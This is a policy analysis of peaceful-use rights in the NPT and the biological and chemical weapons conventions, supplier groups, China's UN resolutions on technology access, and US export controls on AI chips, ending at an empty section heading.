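Iran bases its claim on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers only nuclear technology. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar clauses, which developing countries have long cited against export controls in those fields. Since 2021 China has asked the UN General Assembly to recognise a broader right that belongs to every state and covers any technology with a peaceful use.

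### The biological and chemical clauses

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1993. Both ban the weapons for every party, so neither has a privileged group like the five nuclear-weapon states. Their drafters reused parts of Article IV.

| | NPT, Article IV | BWC, Article X | CWC, Article XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to develop | "Inalienable right", in conformity with Articles I and II | Not stated | Right to research, develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer and use chemicals, subject to the convention |
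| Exchange | Parties facilitate, and have the right to participate in, the "fullest possible exchange" | Almost the same words | Almost the same words |
| Help for others | Parties able to help shall co-operate in doing so | The same, for preventing disease or other peaceful purposes | Not stated |
| Restrictions on trade | Not mentioned | Parties must carry out the convention in a way designed to avoid hampering development and co-operation | A similar rule, plus a ban on restrictions between parties that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken" |
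| Inspection under the treaty | Non-nuclear-weapon states | None | All parties |

Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention repeats most of the second paragraph of the NPT's Article IV but leaves out the first. It therefore gives parties a right to take part in exchange but does not declare an "inalienable right" to do biology. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) states the freedom to develop more plainly than the NPT does, and it is the only one of the three articles that directly limits trade restrictions between parties. But a supplier that considers its controls compatible with the CWC can keep them. SIPRI (2024) notes that none of the three treaties obliges anyone to transfer technology.

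The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention define a weapon largely by its purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. A right to peaceful use therefore covers nearly the whole chemical industry, and exporters often have to examine the buyer more closely than the product.

In chemistry, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can help with that judgement by checking declared plants. The BWC has no inspectors. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that the convention also has no body that decides what Article X requires, so each party interprets the article's scope and the standard for compliance itself.

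### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients and much of the equipment through ordinary trade, and exporting countries had different rules about what needed a licence. Australia invited these countries to compare their controls, and they first met in 1985 as what became known as the Australia Group. The group added biological agents and equipment in the early 1990s and now has more than 40 participants.

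The Australia Group works much like the NSG. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each requires licences to export them under its own law. They tell one another when they refuse a licence, and a member considering a sale that another has refused is expected to consult that member first. The group has no treaty, and its members decide by consensus whom to admit.

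The Chemical Weapons Convention gave developing countries a strong argument against the Australia Group. They were about to renounce chemical weapons and open their industries to inspection, so they asked why they should still need permission from exporting countries. In August 1992, as the negotiations ended, Australia told the other delegations on the group's behalf that members would review their controls "with the aim of removing such measures" for parties in full compliance. Iran, Pakistan, Cuba and others took this as a promise to disband the group once the convention was in force. The group continued to operate after the convention took effect in 1997.

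Its members argue that licensing helps them obey the conventions, which forbid parties to assist anyone in making these weapons. That is a good argument for export controls, but it doesn't explain why a group that most parties cannot influence should write the lists. Developing countries wanted all the parties to negotiate the controls. In the 1990s, during negotiations on an agreement to add inspections to the BWC, some governments also sought a procedure for challenging refused exports. The United States rejected the draft agreement in July 2001, partly because it feared the agreement would weaken existing export controls.

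The critics have not stayed united. India attacked the group for years and then joined it in January 2018.

Syria is the suppliers' best evidence that membership of the CWC does not guarantee compliance. It joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017, while it was subject to inspection. Developing countries can still fairly complain that accepting inspection did not bring them freer trade in chemicals.

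### Co-operation talks under the biological convention in 2026

Developing countries have had more success in seeking assistance. The BWC's 2022 review conference decided to develop a mechanism to support co-operation under Article X, as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Agreement on this was key to consensus at the conference, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025). The conference left the details to a working group that also handles compliance and verification, so governments can trade progress on assistance for progress on those issues.

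At the working group's eighth session, in 2026, delegates from Canada and the Philippines co-ordinated a small group on unsettled parts of the mechanism. CBW Events (2026) reported some progress on a paragraph about the mechanism's fund. Delegates also agreed on a paragraph enlarging the convention's small support unit, but left the number of new staff blank. The talks were still under way when the ninth session opened in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A tenth session was due to run from 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026)).

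The support unit already runs a database that matches requests for help with offers. A fund and more staff would make that help more useful, for instance to a country that needs to train laboratory workers, but an Australia Group member could still refuse to sell that country a fermenter. The mechanism could therefore meet much of the demand for assistance without resolving the dispute over export controls.

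### China's resolutions in the General Assembly

China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Australia Group. In 2021 it took the complaint about both groups' export controls to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors of the draft resolution, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Syria. Syria was an awkward sponsor for a resolution on peaceful use, because the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had suspended its voting rights that April over its use of chemical weapons.

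The resulting resolution was the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). Its preamble recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of goods and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Nearly all these words come from Article IV, but the resolution combines them differently. The NPT calls the right to develop nuclear energy "inalienable", but not the separate right to take part in exchange. The resolution also replaces "all the Parties to the Treaty" with "all States" and does not limit the exchange to nuclear technology.

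In the operative part of the resolution, the Assembly urged states not to keep "any restrictions incompatible with the obligations undertaken", without specifying which obligations. A very similar phrase in Article XI of the CWC refers to obligations under that convention.

The UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution under the same title in December 2022 and a third in December 2024, each with changes:

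| | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the right to exchange | "In accordance with relevant international obligations" | Removed | Removed |
| Complaint about restrictions | Undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist" | The same | They are "undue and increasing", and include "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Control groups | Should be "open to participation by all States" | The same | Should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
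| What should follow | A report by the Secretary-General | More dialogue | More dialogue, perhaps leading to "guiding principles" |

From 2022, the text states the right without a condition, whereas even Article IV qualifies the right to develop nuclear energy. The change is easy to miss because all three versions warn against using peaceful exchange as a cover for proliferation and leave states' non-proliferation obligations intact.

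The 2024 version criticizes national sanctions more harshly than the earlier texts did, but is milder about the supplier groups. SIPRI reads it as supporting a less radical overhaul of those groups, which probably made it easier for their members to vote for it.

The Secretary-General's 2022 report collected governments' views on which restrictions were undue, how to balance non-proliferation with peaceful use, and what to do next. The Assembly did not assign anyone to judge those views. It took note of them in 2022, and in 2024 it encouraged states to base further talks on them, without requesting another report. "Undue" therefore remains undefined, as it does in the NPT's 2010 action plan.

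### The votes

The UN General Assembly adopted the first resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The second received 94 votes in favour. The third passed by 105 to 53, with 24 abstentions, the first time more than half of the UN's 193 members had voted for the text. The United States, most European countries and their allies made up most of the opposition.

China gained 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, as abstentions fell by eight and 19 more states took part. The number of votes against did not fall overall. SIPRI found the same pattern when it compared 2022 with 2024. Of the 15 states that newly voted in favour, seven had abstained in 2022, six had registered no vote, and only Liberia and Nauru had voted against. Four states that had voted in favour in 2022 no longer did so in 2024.

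Members of the supplier groups were divided over the three resolutions. South Africa, Russia and Kazakhstan voted for all of them, while India and Mexico abstained. Brazil, which had just chaired both the NSG and the Missile Technology Control Regime, switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024. Argentina, a member of all the main groups, switched from abstaining to voting against.

The Assembly adopted a fourth resolution on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. According to the foreign ministry's summary, published in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution protects developing countries' lawful rights to use technology peacefully and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own obligations. A ministry spokesman linked the resolution to the rapid development of AI and condemned a technological "iron curtain" (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, 2026).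 He said the resolution had again passed by a wide margin but gave no figures.

### Why Western governments voted against

Many governments saw the resolutions as an attack on the supplier groups, and some said during the 2024 debate that China's real grievance was Western trade restrictions. This was plausible because the United States had been tightening controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it wants a "non-discriminatory" export control order. But China's motive does not explain why 104 other states voted with it. SIPRI thinks the resolutions reflected wider grievances, perhaps more about national controls and sanctions than about the supplier groups.

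Western governments also repeated the suppliers' argument about trust, and cited studies finding that countries that adopt export controls trade more in high-technology goods. These studies are weak evidence that controls increase trade, because countries with advanced industries have both more to trade and more reason to adopt controls. The correlation would probably appear even if controls slightly reduced trade.

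The evidence on the other side is not much better. According to SIPRI, the Assembly's debates dealt mostly with the share of trade that controls cover and the number of licences granted or refused. Recent research suggests that supply restrictions are one obstacle among many, and that sanctions often matter more than export controls. If so, opening the Australia Group to every country would do little to help one whose banks are under sanctions.

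SIPRI found few if any signs by December 2024 that the resolutions had hurt the supplier groups' work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had done far more damage, because Russia can block consensus in three of the groups. The longer-term risk is that developing countries, many of which voluntarily copy the groups' control lists into their own law, will stop doing so. Exporters outside the groups would then be an obvious choice for buyers trying to avoid the controls. SIPRI recommends that the groups publish more about their work and let outsiders contribute to it.

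### From a treaty right to a general entitlement

The right in Article IV belongs only to parties to the NPT, nearly all of which have renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspection. China's resolutions recognise a right for states that have done none of this. Pakistan, one of the original sponsors, never joined the NPT. The Non-Aligned Movement has itself called for a ban on nuclear transfers to states outside the NPT that lack full safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified right of "all States" to exchange.

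For many other technologies, such as quantum computers, no treaty bans military use, so a buyer cannot show that it is complying with one, and no inspectorate checks what it does with the technology. The United States argues that Chinese policy deliberately passes civilian advances to the military, and that it must therefore treat any export to China as a possible transfer to the defence industry. China can deny this, but it has no equivalent of an IAEA report to support its denial.

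The case for the broader right is still respectable. If Goodman is correct that the NPT only recognises a freedom states already had, that freedom cannot depend on whether a treaty covers the technology. Buyers of most other dual-use goods also have no forum comparable to the review conference where buyers of nuclear equipment can complain every five years. The lack of inspections does not rule out the right, because the BWC has never had any and its parties still accept Article X.

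These arguments support a freedom to develop technology and perhaps a forum for complaints. They give much weaker support to a right to exchange, which depends on someone else's willingness to sell. Under the NPT and the two conventions, suppliers got the other parties' promise not to make the weapons in return. Even the BWC, which has no inspectors, contains that promise. Under a general right to exchange, suppliers would give up some of their discretion in return for only a warning against abuse.

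The resolutions do not bind suppliers. General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of customary law, but the International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that resolutions passed with many negative votes and abstentions did not show it. Here the 53 opponents include most of the countries whose exports are at issue. Goodman, writing about the NPT, goes further, saying that expressions of rights have no practical effect. That may be too dismissive of a text that its supporters want to turn into guiding principles.

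China's conduct suggests it would not accept an unlimited right of access either. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths and related technology on national security grounds, then suspended them for a year after a deal with Washington. According to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026), China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in March 2026 that AI, gene editing and synthetic biology could aid proliferation and needed global rules. In the same statement he opposed the abuse of export controls in the name of non-proliferation. The two positions are compatible if all states write the rules together, but the resolutions do not contain the promises or inspections those rules would need.

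## American export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips are the closest thing so far to an international limit on compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, writes them under American law. They reach most of the world because nearly every maker of advanced chips depends on American technology. In January 2025 BIS gave most countries a numerical cap on chips, but the next administration dropped the caps before anyone had to comply.

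### Which chips need a licence

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, along with equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it passed two thresholds. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

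Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold. Its successor, the H100, scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. They matched the originals on most AI calculations but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, so they needed no licence.

BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the data-exchange test and added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A second category covers somewhat weaker chips. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20,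 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just low enough to fall outside both categories.

The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo needed a licence wherever they operated.

### The caps of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and Germany, could buy chips without a cap. Macau and 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, remained almost entirely barred from buying them. All other countries, including India, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the EU's 27 members, were in a middle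 group.

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in several ways. The figures below are in H100s or their equivalent.

| Route | Limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 chips a year for each buyer, outside the country's cap | The buyer certifies its total |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 chips for the whole country, 2025–2027 | BIS approves each licence |
| Ordinary licence, after an agreement between governments | About 100,000 for the country | The government commits itself to protecting the chips |
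| Approved national company | About 40,000 per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | The company meets American security standards |
| Approved company from the United States or an allied country | 7% of the company's worldwide AI compute in any one middle-group country, and 25% outside the allied group | The same, and American companies keep at least half their compute at home |

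According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the security standards covered ownership, staff, supply chains and protection against hacking. Chips that went to approved companies did not count against the country's cap of 50,000, so a government could get far more if its companies accepted American conditions.

BIS set the company limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It said buyers in the middle group could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The limits were a compute cap, because the US government had estimated what frontier AI would require and allowed most other countries somewhat less.

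The rule also restricted the trained parameters, or weights, of unpublished models that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. This applied even to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by American controls. An Indian company could have trained such a model at home, but would then have needed an American licence to send the weights to most other countries. The rule therefore restricted what some states could do with their own work, as well as their access to chips.

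*The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that every middle-group country received the same allocation. India had the same cap as Malta. BIS planned to review the numbers every year with three other American departments. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions ten months of prior talks with companies, legislators and foreign partners, but the capped countries had no vote.

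### Complaints from the middle group

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Two of its members said they were concerned about the limits on some EU countries and argued that selling the EU chips without restriction was in America's interest. They presented the EU as a good customer and a security partner, and did not claim that anyone had a right to compute. Under the rules, a German company could buy chips freely but would have needed American authorisation to move them to a data centre in Poland. *Silent Saboteurs*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, described this as fracturing the EU's internal market.

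India took the matter up directly with Washington. In February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for large-scale American AI infrastructure in India that would identify the obstacles to building it. The negotiation concerned investment and supply, and the joint statement did not mention any entitlement to the technology.

The language of inequality came more from commentators. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) warned of a "two-tiered world order" in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. Critics of the NPT have said much the same about the five nuclear-weapon states. Those critics can cite Article IV, but governments objecting to the chip caps had no comparable text. They also had little reason to develop a legal theory, because a new president was about to take office and might change the rule.

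### Why the rule was withdrawn

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Critics had also warned that foreign competitors would supply the customers American firms had to refuse, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

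The middle group got what it wanted without establishing any right. American chip companies' objections probably mattered more than foreign complaints, since the administration wanted to sell more chips. The caps never constrained a buyer, so they are useful evidence of how governments react to a compute cap but not of how well one works.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The United States has since relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and that the American government would take 25% of the proceeds. Under a subsequent rule, Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications for chips of this class case by case instead of presuming denial. A product's sales to China and Macau may not exceed half its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before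 shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived. In those six months, the United States approved more than 17 times as many chips for its main rival as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a typical middle-group country in three years, although some of the chips may have been weaker than an H100.

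Renting chips abroad has become harder for Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to prevent them from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Operators that already exceed this level have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already declined to enforce.

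It also created something like a middle group. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because the Commerce Secretary considers them a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion, as Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). American companies operating there are largely exempt.

Malaysia, where investors have put nearly $100 billion into data centres since 2021, told data centre operators to comply with US rules on AI chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, then accepted the export rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He objected to how far American authority extends, and asked for much less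 than the Non-Aligned Movement, to which Malaysia belongs, demands for nuclear technology.

The Gulf states still need licences, but they have done well from individual deals. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so each company's allowance exceeded the old default cap for its whole country. Under a published cap, every government at least knew what it could expect and how to get more, whereas deals of this kind favour governments with money to invest and good access to the White House.

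Congress has considered taking some of this discretion away. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to cover remote access. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can with arms sales. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027.

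### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The United States can control chip exports almost alone, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group needs 48 governments to agree. Under the American "foreign direct product" rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American technology needs an American licence. The United States still needs help controlling chipmaking equipment, and Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on it in 2023. Acting alone lets the United States impose controls quickly and reverse them just as quickly. Within 23 months, BIS announced a cap, dropped it, loosened sales to China and tightened remote access. The nuclear suppliers have made only a few major changes to their guidelines since 1977. A government asked to accept a permanent limit on compute could reasonably doubt that American terms would last.

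To justify their export controls, nuclear suppliers can cite the NPT, in which most of their customers have renounced nuclear weapons. American chip controls rest on a domestic statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and no buyer has promised other states anything about AI. The treaties that apply are trade agreements, including those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbid limits on the quantity of exports but make an exception for essential security interests. China filed a WTO complaint against the chip controls in December 2022. Without a treaty on AI, chip suppliers have no duty to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" described in Article IV, but they also have no agreed standard for justifying a refusal.

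The lack of inspection may be the largest difference from the NPT. An NPT party that accepts safeguards can show an IAEA report to a sceptical supplier. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies could similarly get more chips by accepting security conditions, but the American government, not an international agency, judged whether they qualified. A Chinese company could not qualify even by opening its data centres to inspectors. Testing H200s before they leave the United States confirms what the chips can do, but not how they are later used.

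The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips because his officials lacked the records to enforce the rules. Nuclear safeguards depend on records of this kind, and Malaysia's experience shows how few exist for AI chips.

Buyers can also find substitutes for advanced chips faster than for enrichment equipment. They can rent compute in another country, buy from smugglers, use Chinese chips or find a method that needs less computing. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), written for the research institute RAND, models the last of these. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more actors find it worth acquiring. If the compute needed for a given result halved every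 year, a fixed allowance of 50,000 chips would be enough after three years for work that had required 400,000 at the start. The separative work needed for weapon-grade uranium does not shrink in this way. Chip controls can therefore delay a capability, but the government has to keep tightening them to keep the delay constant.

### The effect on Chinese AI

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first American export rule. V3 performed close to the best American models of the time. Chinese companies have since released many of the strongest models with public weights, so the controls have not prevented advanced AI development in China.

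The controls seem to have made compute scarcer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Chinese chips have filled only part of the gap. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese companies have also rented large clusters abroad, which they would have had less reason to do if they could have bought enough chips at home.

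Smuggling and other routes have offset some of the shortage. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. This suggests remote access had been a serious gap in the controls, though it is too early to see any effect on Chinese models. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train models in China and use foreign data centres mainly to run them.

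None of this shows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. DeepSeek might have found its more efficient methods anyway, or the chip shortage might have pushed it to look for them. The controls have also given Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and in May 2025 BIS thought Huawei's chips important enough to warn companies about the risks of using them. If China makes enough advanced chips for itself, the United States can no longer limit Chinese compute by refusing to sell, and any cap on that compute will need China's consent.

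## China's claim of equal rights to develop AI

China has claimed since October 2023 that all countries have equal rights to develop AI. Its diplomats have repeated the claim at the UN, but the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which China drafted, uses the weaker phrase "equal opportunities".

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

President Xi Jinping introduced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip controls. Its central sentence on development is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". In the same paragraph, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and disruption of the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".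 Chinese diplomats commonly use "unilateral coercive measures" to refer to American sanctions.

In the initiative, China claims the freedom to develop AI and also wants countries to share AI knowledge and release AI under open-source terms. It does not claim that anyone has a duty to sell chips. On rule-making, it asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" and a larger voice for developing countries.

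The wording differs from Article IV of the NPT in three ways that could matter later. "Should have" expresses an aim, whereas Article IV treats the right as one that states already hold. The sentence also does not limit the right to peaceful purposes, so a government could read it as covering military systems, although China separately asks governments to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. The right is also "equal" rather than "inalienable". A limit that applied to every country alike would not obviously violate it, but the Diffusion Rule, which favoured 18 allies, clearly would have.

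### What resolution 78/311 contains

China took its proposal to the General Assembly in 2024. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China held four rounds of consultations with other members. On 25 June it tabled a draft with 27 other states, including Cuba, Iran, Pakistan and Zambia. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 July without a vote. By then more than 140 countries, including the United States, had co-sponsored it, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*.

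The UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) does not declare a right to develop AI. The word "rights" appears only in references to human rights and intellectual property. The nearest equivalent is a line in the preamble that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, while respecting intellectual property. This line is not binding, and even if it were, it would be hard to say what a state must do to give another state an equal opportunity.

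The operative part has 15 paragraphs, and 11 of them begin with "encourages" or "calls upon". The Assembly resolves to narrow the gap between countries in AI and to increase co-operation on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use the technology. It encourages countries able to do so to offer training, joint research and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". A supplier that does not agree to the terms therefore has no obligation to provide anything, whereas the parties to Article IV at least "undertake to facilitate" exchange.

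In paragraph 6, the most useful to China, the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems. Ten days before the vote, the U.S. Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. On the day of the vote, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the clause to criticize the proposal. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that Fu called on the United States to lift these "sanctions" and said that they did not foster an inclusive business environment.

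The same resolution covers only non-military AI and "does not touch" development or use for military purposes, which gives the United States a good answer. American officials defend their restrictions on military grounds, so they can argue that the business clause does not apply to those restrictions. China can reply that most of the affected companies are civilian. The resolution assigns nobody to decide between these arguments and contains no test for telling civilian AI from military AI.

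Another line in the preamble allows the same disagreement. The Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and with the UN Charter could hinder AI development. China can apply this to American controls, while the United States could accept it because it does not think its controls break international law.

### What changed in the negotiations

The draft that the UN General Assembly published on 25 June already had the wording the Assembly later adopted, so any concessions came before then. Fu said China had accepted other members' reasonable suggestions. A spokesperson for the American mission said the text had been negotiated to further the approach the United States had set out in its own resolution that March.

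The resolution uses "opportunities" where China's 2023 initiative used "rights", and it omits the initiative's references to monopolies, exclusive groups and coercive measures. The United States and its allies would likely have sought these changes. But without the earlier drafts, it is impossible to tell whether they asked for them or China left out the stronger wording from the start.

China had good reason to leave the language of rights out of its AI text. Its resolutions on peaceful uses of technology, which do recognise an "inalienable right", drew 53 votes against in both 2021 and 2024. By settling for "equal opportunities" in AI, China got a text that no government opposed, but it gave up the wording that would have been most useful in a legal argument about chips.

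### The American-led resolution of March 2024

The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. The United States led it, and 123 countries co-sponsored it, including China. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described China's support as a rare diplomatic victory for Washington. The table compares this resolution (78/265), UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), with the Chinese-led text.

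| | American-led resolution 78/265 | Chinese-led resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Capacity-building in developing countries |
| What countries should have | "Inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" of AI | "Equal opportunities" to develop and use AI |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Compute | Help for developing countries to "harness data and compute resources" | Not mentioned by name |
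| Safety | Testing before deployment, monitoring of risks, no use of systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General principles, with few specific measures |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

The two texts are more alike than the rivalry between their sponsors would suggest. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the states that first tabled both. Only the American-led text mentions compute, and it treats compute as something to help countries use, not something they are entitled to. The March resolution called for a non-discriminatory business environment in nearly the same words before China's did, which helps to explain why the United States could accept them in July.

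That consensus did not last. In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments to discuss policy, according to the United Nations. The United States strongly objected when the Assembly later voted overwhelmingly to approve the panel, AP reported. It would probably be less likely to support a text like 78/311 today.

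### How Chinese officials have used the word "rights"

Chinese officials returned to the language of rights after the resolution, but not consistently.

| Date | Speaker or document | How it describes what countries should have |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 | "Equal opportunities" |
| December 2024 | Fu Cong, Security Council | A right to use emerging technologies "on an equal footing" |
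| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" |
| 24 September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu, Security Council | A "non-discriminatory environment" for technology |
| 25 September 2025 | Ma Zhaoxu, launch of the Global Dialogue | "The rights of all countries to develop AI" |
| May 2026 | Fu Cong, Group of Friends | AI that is not "a game of the rich countries" |

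Fu tied the right most closely to a complaint about discrimination in his speech of 19 December 2024, at a Security Council meeting chaired by the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. He said that discriminatory barriers based on ideology undermine the right of all countries, especially developing ones, to use new technologies equally (Zhang, 2024, *China's envoy*). He also opposed rules that a small number of countries write and impose on others.

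The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, July 2025) is much milder. Its 13 points cover subjects such as data, energy, standards and public services. It calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" and build data centres and computing power faster, but it does not mention a state's right to develop AI or criticise coercive measures. China published the plan at a conference in Shanghai where it was seeking partners, so it had little reason to start an argument.

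China's wording varied between two speeches that Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, gave on consecutive days. In the Security Council, he opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" and said that countries must keep strictly to "peaceful utilization", but he did not refer to a right (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The next day he said that AI governance should uphold sovereign equality and ensure "the rights of all countries to develop AI", with equal participation, decision-making and benefits, but he did not attach a peaceful-use condition (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). To claim a right modelled on Article IV, China would need to combine the right in the second speech with the peaceful-use condition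 in the first.

Ma's appeal to sovereign equality is the closest any of these statements comes to a legal basis. Equality under the UN Charter supports a freedom to develop AI, because one state has no general authority to forbid research in another, but it also leaves suppliers free to refuse a sale.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

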